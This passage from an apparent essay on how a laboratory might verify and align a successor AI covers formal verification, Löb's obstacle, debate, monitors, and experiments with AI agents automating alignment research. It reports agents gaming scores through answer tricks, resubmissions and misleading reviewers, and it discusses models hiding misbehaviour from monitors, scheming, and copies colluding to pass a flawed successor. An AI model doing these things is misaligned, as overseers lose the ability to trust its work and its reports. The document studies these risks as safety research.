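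But nobody can yet recognise an aligned AI in this way. As a fallback, jacobt suggests that the oracle could learn from people's ratings of designs and then write one that they would rate highly. jacobt concedes that this could lead to manipulation, since the oracle would again be searching for a high score from a flawed checker.

### Using verified programs to verify more

Barstad proposes a more gradual plan, beginning in *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*. The staff would confine a superintelligent AI and ask it for narrow programs that are as easy as possible to understand and test. If they wanted good chess moves, they would ask for a program that finds them. They could then read its code, play thousands of games against it, and have separate copies of the AI write the same program in other ways to see whether the results agree.

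It is harder to hide a trick in a program that handles every case by the same simple rule. For example, a calculator with special circuitry for 237 + 418 would look suspicious, because addition doesn't require it.

The staff would then use the programs they had verified to check things they couldn't check before. One program might prove that two pieces of code always give the same output. Another might predict how careful people would judge an argument, and the staff could test its predictions against records of real judgements. With these tools they might check more complicated programs and eventually the design of an aligned AI.

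An early mistake could spread through this process, because later checks rely on earlier ones. Small chances of error add up over many rounds, as they do when people divide alignment work into many small tasks. A hostile AI would also have reason to focus on putting one subtle flaw in an early tool.

A commenter on Barstad's post objects that finding the right specification is one of the biggest challenges in formal methods, the field that uses mathematics to verify software. The commenter adds that an unfriendly AI is poorly suited to that job. For example, if the specification for sorting a list requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. These two requirements are enough for sorting, but nobody knows what requirements alignment would need.

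Barstad's tools could help with this too, by searching for pieces of code that fit the same description but behave very differently. The search would soon find the one that returns an empty list. The staff would still have to recognise which differences mattered. Anyone can see the problem in the sorting example, but two successor designs might differ only in a situation that none of the reviewers understands.

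### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general approach called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of the world in which the AI acts, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification in that model or puts a limit on the risk that it won't.

Such a guarantee depends on the model of the world as well as the specification. Suppose a verifier proves that an AI running a power grid will cause a blackout less than once in a thousand years, assuming that power lines fail independently. If a heatwave brings down ten lines on the same afternoon, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to the real grid. A model for a general-purpose successor would also have to include people, institutions and other AIs.

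ARIA, a British research funding agency, took up the approach in a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so funding specialised ones no longer made sense. He also argues that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than an ordinary test, because the AI has to prove its code is correct in all cases, including those no tester would try.

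In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, says it moved £18 million from training models to building tools for proof and verification. She wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A good precedent is an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. However, proofs have historically become much harder to produce as systems grow. ARIA hopes that AI can change this.

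Ammann says that as AI takes over the proving, people mainly have to worry about the specifications and assumptions, so the programme funds ways to help them find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. It considers specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which raises the same problem of choosing a baseline as an impact penalty does. The programme aims to verify things such as software, hardware and control systems. It does not try to prove that the AI agents producing the proofs are aligned, and Ammann lists their reliability among the open questions.

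### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers argue that a general check for safety is mathematically impossible. They rely on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give an intuitive version of the proof. Suppose someone claims to have a perfect verifier of alignment. An opponent can write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, then misbehaves if the verifier approves it and behaves well if the verifier rejects it, so the verifier is wrong in both cases.

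*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies a similar argument to harm. The paper describes a program that runs some other program, *T*, and then harms people. The first program does harm only if *T* eventually stops. A perfect harm detector could therefore tell whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

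Both proofs are sound, but they concern a checker that must be right about every possible program. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the containment result covers only arbitrary programs. The laboratory needs to verify just one program, and it can choose which one. It can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and refuse to run anything the checker can't confirm is safe. Such a checker will reject some safe designs, but it never has to approve a dangerous one. Many programming languages already use a limited form of this approach, rejecting some programs that would have run correctly because the language's rules can't establish this.

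Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems from parts with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. They also describe a simple wrapper for any model that always finishes its computation. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that every final output passes the judge's check, but somebody still has to write a judge that can detect harmful outputs.

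Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence needs a general programming language and takes the state of the world as its input. Engineers have verified an operating-system kernel written in C, a fully general language, so the first objection is weak. The second is stronger, because a proof about the successor's effects requires a reliable model of everything it might affect.

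For trained neural networks, the practical obstacle is the amount of computation needed. A network with a fixed input size and a fixed number of steps always finishes, so in principle the staff could test every input. But an input of 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, has around 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods avoid trying them all, but Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites proofs that checking even simple properties can take an impractical amount of computation for common kinds of network. These are worst-case results, so a network designed for easy verification might still be practical to check, but developers don't currently build their most capable models that way.

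### Why an agent cannot simply vouch for its own reasoning

The laboratory's AI might try to approve a successor because the successor reasons the same way it does. A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows why this fails for an agent that insists on proof.

Suppose the AI and its successor use the same formal theory, *T*, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules. The successor will act only when *T* proves that the action is safe. The AI can't list those actions in advance, because it wants a successor that will think of better ones than it can. It therefore tries to argue in general that the successor's actions will be safe, because the successor acts only on what *T* proves, and whatever *T* proves is true.

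To make this argument inside *T*, the AI has to prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" for every relevant statement *P*. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this for a given *P* only if it already proves *P*. The theorem's proof uses a self-referring sentence, *L*, which states "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". Logicians have a standard way to construct such sentences. Assume that *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*".

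1. If *T* proves *L*, it can also verify that it has done so. Putting these two facts together gives *P*, so *T* proves *P*.
2. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *P*".
3. With the starting assumption, *T* can shorten this to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*".
4. That sentence is *L*, so *T* has now proved *L* and can verify that it has.
5. *P* follows, so *T* proves *P*.

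A theory that could prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" for every statement *P* would also prove "0 = 1". *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". The AI could therefore approve the successor only by proving in advance that each of the successor's actions is safe, and it would then have little need for a successor.

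Researchers have found partial ways round this. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* summarises a 2013 result by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that an agent can vouch for a reasoner that uses a strictly weaker theory. The weaker theory limits what the successor can prove in principle, but the successor could still be faster and more inventive. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on the wider problem. According to *A simple model of the Loebstacle*, their approach has one part of the agent suggest actions and another verify them, with a descending chain of theories, each able to prove the next consistent. An AI that started with ten such theories would run out after nine successors.

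An agent that assumes its successors are reliable has a different problem, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it reasons that the next day's version will press the button, so it waits and never presses it. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on open problems, some constructions avoid both this paradox and Löb's obstacle, but researchers remain dissatisfied with them.

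*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes another remedy, in which the successor proves theorems but takes no actions. The first agent can then check each proof before acting, and the successor is again an oracle, with an oracle's advantages and limits.

Agents that use probabilities can trust their future reasoning more easily. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it thinks for longer. Roughly speaking, on the assumption that it will later be more than 95% confident of a statement, it gives that statement a probability of at least 95%. It therefore trusts its future beliefs without having to prove each one now. This trust doesn't extend to goals, and *Embedded Agency* treats giving a new agent the right values as a further problem.

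Löb's theorem has little direct bearing on today's AI systems. A trained neural network doesn't act only on theorems of a fixed theory, and developers don't ask it to prove that its successor is safe. They rely on tests and judgement, which are fallible but not subject to Löb's theorem. Critics of this research add that engineers routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, even if they can't prove them about all programs. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* thinks the obstacle matters for AI that rewrites itself until it becomes superintelligent, but would prefer research on systems with one level that the AI can't change.

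*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) demonstrates something close to this on a small scale. A program can change the rules a computer uses to run it, but only if each change comes with a proof that a separate, trusted gate can check. The gate accepted a new rule that made "2 3 4" mean multiplying the numbers, because programs that already worked still gave the same results. It rejected a rule that would have doubled every numerical result. The gate itself can change only if another gate above it approves. A language model could write the changes and the proofs without anyone having to trust it. The method preserves a property that people have already stated precisely, so it suits interpreters and compilers better than an AI whose good behaviour nobody has defined.

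### Debate

When the staff have no formal specification, they can ask other AIs to look for faults. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed doing this by having two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, with a reward only for the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending it.

Debate is well suited to claims that no bad case exists. One AI argues that the successor's design is safe, and the other has an incentive to find an input on which the successor misbehaves. The judge has to examine only that input. Similarly, proving that White can always win at chess might require following trillions of possible games, but if both players are perfect, watching one game is enough. In theory, a judge who can follow only short arguments could use debate to settle questions far too hard to check directly.

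Debate can fail when arguments are long. Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. The honest opponent knows that the conclusion is false but can't point to the mistake, so the judge may side with the dishonest debater. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a solution called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones. The estimator estimates the probability that each is true, and the prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge. The estimator no longer has to find the faulty step. If it gives each of the 100 steps a 99% probability of being right, and the steps are independent, the probability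 that all are right is about 37%, which is too low to establish the conclusion.

An honest debater can provably win with about as much computation as its opponent if the arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. A sound argument with 100 essential steps may fail this condition, and nobody knows whether the case for a successor's safety could meet it. The proof also assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly. It is a mathematical result, not a measurement of how well today's models debate.

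Experiments have had mixed results. In a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people judged contested factual claims about Covid-19 about 10% more accurately after a debate between two AIs than after advice from one. Also in 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues used simple games to estimate how well weaker AIs could oversee stronger ones. They measured strength in Elo points, the scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. Against a system 400 points stronger, even the best-planned chain of overseers would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in a game of deception, 10.0% in finding planted flaws in code and 9.4% in a war game.

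Debate did best of the four, but it still failed nearly half the time, which is too often to justify launching a successor. The overseers nearly always failed to find planted flaws in code, which is perhaps the task closest to the laboratory's problem. These figures come from artificial games and a fitted model, so they indicate how quickly oversight may weaken as the gap grows but can't be used to predict what would happen with a particular successor.

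AI monitors also have the same weaknesses as tests and graders. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Kale and colleagues in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew they were being monitored, and a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which training against a monitor encouraged models to hide misbehaviour.

### Judging one's own work

The simplest AI critic is the model that did the work, or another copy of it. A model that writes a program in one pass can sometimes notice a mistake when it reads the program again. But like a student marking their own essay, it will probably miss any mistake that comes from misunderstanding the subject.

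Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found, also in 2025, that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If this trend continues, independent critics will be hardest to find for the most advanced systems.

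To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a critic misses 20% of serious flaws. If five critics made their mistakes independently, all five would miss a flaw only 0.03% of the time. But if the five are copies, and half the flaws that one misses are flaws that none of them can detect, at least 10% of serious flaws will get past all five. Adding more copies would not lower that 10% minimum.

Debate rewards the copies for disagreeing, which gives them a reason to look for flaws but doesn't help them find flaws in a blind spot they share. It may also fail if the copies are all trying to get the same successor passed, since each could lose a few debates on minor points and stay silent about the flaw that matters. The staff could use critics with different training and plant known flaws to see how many the critics find. If the critics found 45 out of 50, the staff would have a fair estimate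 of how well they catch that kind of flaw, but not of how well they catch kinds nobody thought to plant.

### Is alignment unsolvable?

Großmann uses many of these difficulties to argue that researchers shouldn't treat alignment as a problem they can solve once and for all. Human intentions conflict and change, partly under the influence of AI, so developers have no single fixed target. Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it in every situation. And even if each system met it, groups of systems could still cause serious harm.

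Großmann uses "unsolvable" to mean that there is no general guarantee of alignment. Großmann accepts that the mathematical results concern the worst case, and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified aims under restricted conditions. This is a strong objection to a laboratory that expects to certify its successor once and never check it again. It has less force against Carlsmith's standard, which requires that the successor not seize power and that staff be able to use its main abilities safely. A laboratory could meet that standard without being able to prove in advance that it would.

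But rare failures add up. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on each use has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a billion uses. Whether that is acceptable depends on the failure. A company can refund customers if its billing system occasionally charges the wrong amount, but people may have no chance to correct an AI that takes control of its own servers. Developers could focus their strongest guarantees on irreversible failures, but Großmann doubts that people can identify all of these beforehand, because small changes can have large effects in a complex society.

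The claim about groups matters for methods that verify a system piece by piece. If every part of a program finishes, so does a finite sequence of those parts, but good conduct may not carry over from the parts to the whole in this way. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues of models trained to follow Claude's constitution, in which organisations of several agents achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Nobody had established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so the study can't show that perfectly aligned agents would form a bad group. It still gives the staff a reason to test a successor as the group of agents they intend to deploy, even if each agent has passed on its own.

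Großmann recommends continuous monitoring, clear responsibility for what AI agents do, and institutions that can adapt quickly, rather than a single certificate. This suits harms that society can notice and repair, such as AI agents flooding a public office with applications. It offers less protection against a successor whose first serious failure would leave people unable to respond. The staff would need strong evidence before switching on such a successor, and if the impossibility argument is right, they would have to decide without a guarantee.

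## Using each generation of AI to align the next

If the staff have to decide without a guarantee, they can at least make each decision smaller. They could ask today's system to help align a slightly stronger one, then ask that one to help align the next, rather than asking today's system to design a superintelligence. This is a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, and Anthropic has begun to test parts of it.

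### The loop

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes this staged handover in detail. Many copies of the current system, agent N, work with human researchers on ways to align its successor, agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely it is that agent N+1 is not scheming. A scheming system strategically pursues a hidden objective, so a model that cheats on an impossible coding task is misbehaving but not necessarily scheming. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys agent N+1, which then helps assess agent N+2.

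The assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated. If a company assessed 100 systems at a 1% risk of scheming, about one of them should be scheming. The assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge agent N+1's research well enough to assess agent N+2.

The loop needs a first agent that isn't scheming. Agent 0 helps produce the evidence about agent 1, agent 1 helps with agent 2, and so on, so a scheming agent 0 could corrupt every later assessment. The loop can't establish that agent 0 isn't scheming, so people have to check this themselves while the system is still weak enough to study. Developers then try to keep each step small, as in Christiano's ALBA scheme, so that agent N can do whatever extra research agent N+1 requires.

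People do less of the work as the agents improve. At first, the agents might raise a model's score on a safety measure, build test environments and watch other models for misbehaviour. People choose the measures, judge what the results imply for real use and put the assessment together. Later, the agents propose new measures and whole lines of research, and write assessments that may rely on unfamiliar concepts. People then act more like a funding body, reading the results and deciding which research to support next.

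At some point, human researchers' approval could become a formality. Suppose AI agents complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, which is 40,000 hours of work. If the company has 100 researchers who each spend eight hours a day checking it, each of them has to check 50 hours of work every hour. They could still refuse to deploy a system, but they would have little idea whether the results were genuine.

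### The case for letting AI do the research

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed aiming for a "minimal viable product" (MVP) for alignment, a system just capable and aligned enough to speed up alignment research. Carlsmith develops the idea in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). His "alignment MVP" is an AI that safely performs all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

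Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People could do all the work themselves, or they could build an alignment MVP and finish the job with its help. If people could align a superintelligence alone, they could also build the MVP, because that is no harder, and having it would not stop them from finishing. So the second route is possible whenever the first is, and might be possible even when the first is not. He notes that everyone assumes AI will gradually take over the work of making AI more capable, so nobody expects people to build a superintelligence by hand.

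If AI speeds up capabilities research while safety research still depends on a few slow humans, those humans will probably run out of time unless developers hold back.

Carlsmith expects AI to become capable of useful alignment research before a disaster. Any AI that could take control from people could probably also do alignment research at the level of top experts, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. In the earlier notation, this puts *u*, the power needed for useful alignment work, at or below *d*, the power needed for a disaster. But an AI that can do the research won't necessarily do it well for people, and he thinks the main difficulty is getting it to do the work safely.

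Using each generation of AI to align the next depends on whether people can tell good research from bad. Carlsmith is hopeful about what he calls empirical alignment research because it resembles ordinary science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. He is less hopeful about conceptual research, which people can often test only by thinking hard about it. He would automate the empirical work first, then use it to improve the evaluation of everything else. For example, before anyone relied on debate to judge a new theory of alignment, agents could run thousands of experiments on whether debate helps people find planted mistakes.

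People also judge research partly by who produced it. A scientist reading a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. The staff have less evidence of this kind about an AI, so they have to rely more on the work itself. Carlsmith also lists some more ordinary ways to fail. Alignment is a young field with few good examples to train on, and companies might not give the agents enough time, money or computing power.

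### Handing over completely

Humans could still supervise an alignment MVP. On a more ambitious defence of the plan, once supervision stops making a difference, a developer should compare the agents with the people they would replace. Human staff make mistakes, leak secrets and occasionally have bad motives, so replacing them with agents that were both more capable and more trustworthy could make the work safer.

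Developers could test an agent's capability fairly directly, for example by removing a year of safety research from its training data and seeing whether it can rediscover the main results. Trustworthiness is harder to test, because developers need to know that the agent will stay as safe as it appears. The case for this approach relies on the claim that an agent which behaves well on similar tasks is unlikely to change abruptly when the real work starts, unless it has been faking its good behaviour. Human researchers could then concentrate on detecting and preventing such deception, and leave the alignment of superintelligence to the AI agents that succeed them.

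Being as careful as human researchers is a modest standard for AI agents. If the researchers would have failed to align a superintelligence, the agents could fail too, and sooner.

Flaws could also build up from one generation to the next. If each handover has a 2% chance of letting through a serious flaw that later agents never correct, the chance of this happening at least once in ten handovers is about 18%. Taking 20 smaller steps at 1% each gives about the same total, so smaller steps help only if the risk per handover falls faster than the size of the step.

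Defenders reply that later agents may correct flaws. They compare alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push but leaves the bowl after a large one. An honest agent that noticed its judgement slipping would want to repair it, and a varied group of agents could watch one another for drift. Variety matters because one persuasive bad idea could spread unopposed through a population of identical copies. Nobody knows whether alignment would correct itself in this way.

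Critics of the handover ask how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. If a panel of judges keeps rewarding reassuring essays, training on its verdicts will produce more of them. Defenders propose training agents to revise their opinions as the most careful people do, then giving them far more time to think than any person has. This might work if developers can recognise careful thinking without knowing what conclusion it should reach. The critics have some reason to doubt that they can, since an AI can also learn to imitate a plausible train of thought.

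The two sides also disagree about what to do when a detector finds signs of scheming. Training the agent until the detector no longer finds them could remove the scheming or teach the agent to hide it. Defenders would keep a second detector out of training and use it to check which happened. This gives them real evidence the first time, but less each time they use the second detector to choose between training methods.

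### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Anthropic has tested the early stage of the loop on problems where a program can score the result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A weak model teaches a student model with about eight times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The teacher makes many mistakes, so a student that copied it exactly would be no better. The agents had to find a training method that drew out more of the student's own ability.

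The measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the student would achieve if it learned from correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right and the best possible score is 80%, a student that gets 70% right has recovered half the gap, or 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents, sharing their results on a forum, recovered 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work. The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour for each agent.

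The agents could submit as many predictions for scoring as they liked, so some of the 0.97 may be luck on that test. Results on new tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths problems and 0.47 on coding problems, about twice what people had managed on coding. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on maths but made the results on code worse. When Anthropic's researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that their first attempt was too simple, but acknowledge that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

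Some agents exploited the scoring as well. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Others used repeated submissions to work out answers that the researchers had hidden. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

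### Ten known faults

The second study tested repairs to alignment itself, and its designers did more to protect the scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery, making up facts, invading privacy, seeking power, hiding uncertainty and helping with disguised harmful requests.

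Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. A monitor then compared the paper with the code. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents couldn't copy good behaviour from a stronger model or use any of the test data.

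For each fault, the agents worked to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, average 0.63 but have a geometric mean of 0.43. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. Requiring progress on every benchmark mattered because methods that the agents developed against a single benchmark did not carry over to others.

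The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. On another benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always held in conversations where an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and Chen and his co-authors tested the researchers' ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. The best proposals were much closer, with the agents' best 20% better than the best human one.

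The contest was uneven because the people submitted an idea once and could not improve it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so suffers from the optimiser's curse. Chen and his co-authors therefore regard the result as support for a division of labour, in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison. This division is attractive because an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher about $150.

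Giving agents a human idea as a starting point didn't improve their results in the second study, although different starting points had helped a great deal in the earlier one by stopping the agents from all pursuing the same approach. Agents in the second study still tended to pursue similar approaches. On flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own less flattering answers, and on power-seeking, 95% relied on a single family of techniques.

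A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. Most of the flagged agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, while others had imitated the benchmarks or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the flagged methods was among those the study reports as its best. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because this model's reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat, but warns that future models' reasoning might not.

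### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

In these experiments, a strong AI repaired much weaker ones, but the loop requires a weaker AI to align a stronger one. Chen and his co-authors made an early attempt at this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to correct the same ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, with all its alignment training, closed 72% of it.

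This is the closest these studies came to agent N aligning agent N+1, and it worked surprisingly well. But the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index, so the result is only weak evidence about larger jumps in capability. The early version had also already received some alignment training.

The measurement is also weaker here. In the main experiment, the automated auditor was an independent test because the agents were working to improve other scores. Here, Sonnet 5 was working to improve the auditor's score, so a high score partly reflects success at satisfying the auditor. The released model's extra training presumably also covers many things besides these ten faults. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that 2,400 examples could replace most of that training.

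### Errors without a saboteur

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan can fail even if the agents are not scheming and could find a solution, because people misjudge some of the work and the agents learn the same errors.

They distinguish between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether the answer is right, and fuzzy tasks, where they may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Few people could define a bus precisely, but nearly everyone can tell whether a photograph contains one. The dangerous tasks are those that people systematically misjudge.

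Deciding what an experiment shows about alignment is often a task of this kind. A company can't let a powerful system do serious harm as a test, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the real system. Even work that seems crisp requires such judgements. An agent that searches another model for faults has to choose which faults to look for, how to set up each situation and which examples to report.

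Human scientists misjudge evidence as well. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They eventually gave up the idea because of Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Scientists usually correct such mistakes because later experiments expose them. But if researchers wrongly judge a dangerous AI system to be safe, they may discover the mistake only after the system has been deployed.

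Training AI on reviewers' approval already tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss, and some of these may look nothing like human mistakes. For instance, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals its purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher is unlikely to do. The amount of research makes this worse, because hurried reviewers miss more errors.

### Ten studies and one assumption

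Even if each study is sound, people can reach a wrong overall assessment by combining the studies badly. Suppose ten studies examine the successor, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion.

Now suppose the ten studies share an assumption about how AI systems come to behave as they do, and there is a 5% chance that it is false in a way that makes all ten wrong. The chance that all ten clear a scheming system is then at least 5%, however good the studies are otherwise.

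| Number of studies | All wrong, if errors are independent | All wrong, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5% |

Each study is wrong 10% of the time in both columns, so checking the studies one at a time would not reveal which column applies. When the studies share an assumption, nearly all the benefit comes from the second study, and the last seven raise confidence but add almost no further benefit.

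If the staff initially thought there was a 20% chance that the successor was scheming, and the studies always clear an honest system, ten clean results should lower their estimate to about 1.2%. If they treated the studies as independent, they would lower it to 1 in 40 billion.

Studies by similar agents are likely to share errors, as AI critics do, and human reviewers also share biases. This could easily happen in experiments like Anthropic's, where 98% of the methods trained models on less flattering answers. If that training had only taught models to recognise tests for flattery, all of those methods would have failed for the same reason.

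Some connections between studies are easy to see, such as a shared technique, but others appear only when something changes. If a successor learned to influence its own training, for example, all the studies that had assumed it couldn't would fail together. The staff could simplify matters by asking an agent to pick the few most important studies, but they would then be relying on the agent's judgement of importance.

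### What benchmark success leaves open

Chen and his co-authors chose their problem partly to avoid these difficulties. Benchmarks that people had fixed in advance measured whether a method worked, so the agents had no human reviewer to persuade. The researchers accept that their results may not extend to work that people find hard to judge.

Suppose an agent raises a model's score on an honesty benchmark from 40 to 90. Even if the score is accurate, the staff still have to judge whether the model would tell them the truth when a lie would prevent its replacement. A benchmark also covers only faults that somebody has already described. Others may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, even though they could become dangerous in a stronger model.

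The time each test takes is another limit. In a month, one processor could run more than 1,400 half-hour training attempts, but only ten tests for a fault that appeared after an agent had worked for three days. If capability results remained quick to measure, capability research would slow down less, and alignment could fall behind even with AI doing the research on both.

The experiments still matter, because agents that can repair known faults let human researchers spend more time on the judgements that nobody knows how to automate. But the experiments are much stronger evidence for the early stage of the loop, in which people still make those judgements, than for the later stage.

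### Training agents for judgement

If direct human feedback can't teach agents this work, developers need another way to train them. Bowkis and colleagues consider two candidates.

The first is generalisation, in which developers train agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests measure something other than honesty, the agent will learn to predict that instead. Developers can't measure how well the skill carries over unless they can judge the harder task, so they would need either a better way of judging it or a theory of generalisation good enough to predict how well the skill will carry over.

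Scalable oversight methods might provide the better way of judging. They help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate unaided, usually by dividing it into parts. Some parts would still require difficult judgement, such as how much an experiment on a small model reveals about the successor. This is acceptable if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established that it would be. The method must also recombine the parts correctly. Debate, one of these methods, usually treats a conclusion as following from a chain of logical steps, while a safety assessment combines many uncertain findings whose errors may be correlated. In the example above, an adequate method would have to give 5% when the obvious calculation gives 1 in 10 billion.

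Researchers can test both approaches on problems whose answers they know. They could give an agent the notes from a research project that finished after the agent's training data ends, and compare its conclusions with the project's. Or they could ask one team to hide mistakes in a large collection of papers and see how many another team finds with AI help. Success would be encouraging, although these tests only use problems that people have already solved.

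### How hard is the rest of the problem?

Researchers who agree about these experiments can still disagree about how much of the alignment problem remains. In 2025 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued that alignment remains hard even though he considers present models fairly well aligned. He expects developers to succeed at removing faults they can detect, and the ten faults in Anthropic's experiment are of this kind. But he thinks developers have hardly begun to face the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves, because people can still read and judge most of what today's models produce. He is especially concerned about training AI on long tasks in the outside world, because this may favour systems that seek power as a means to almost any end.

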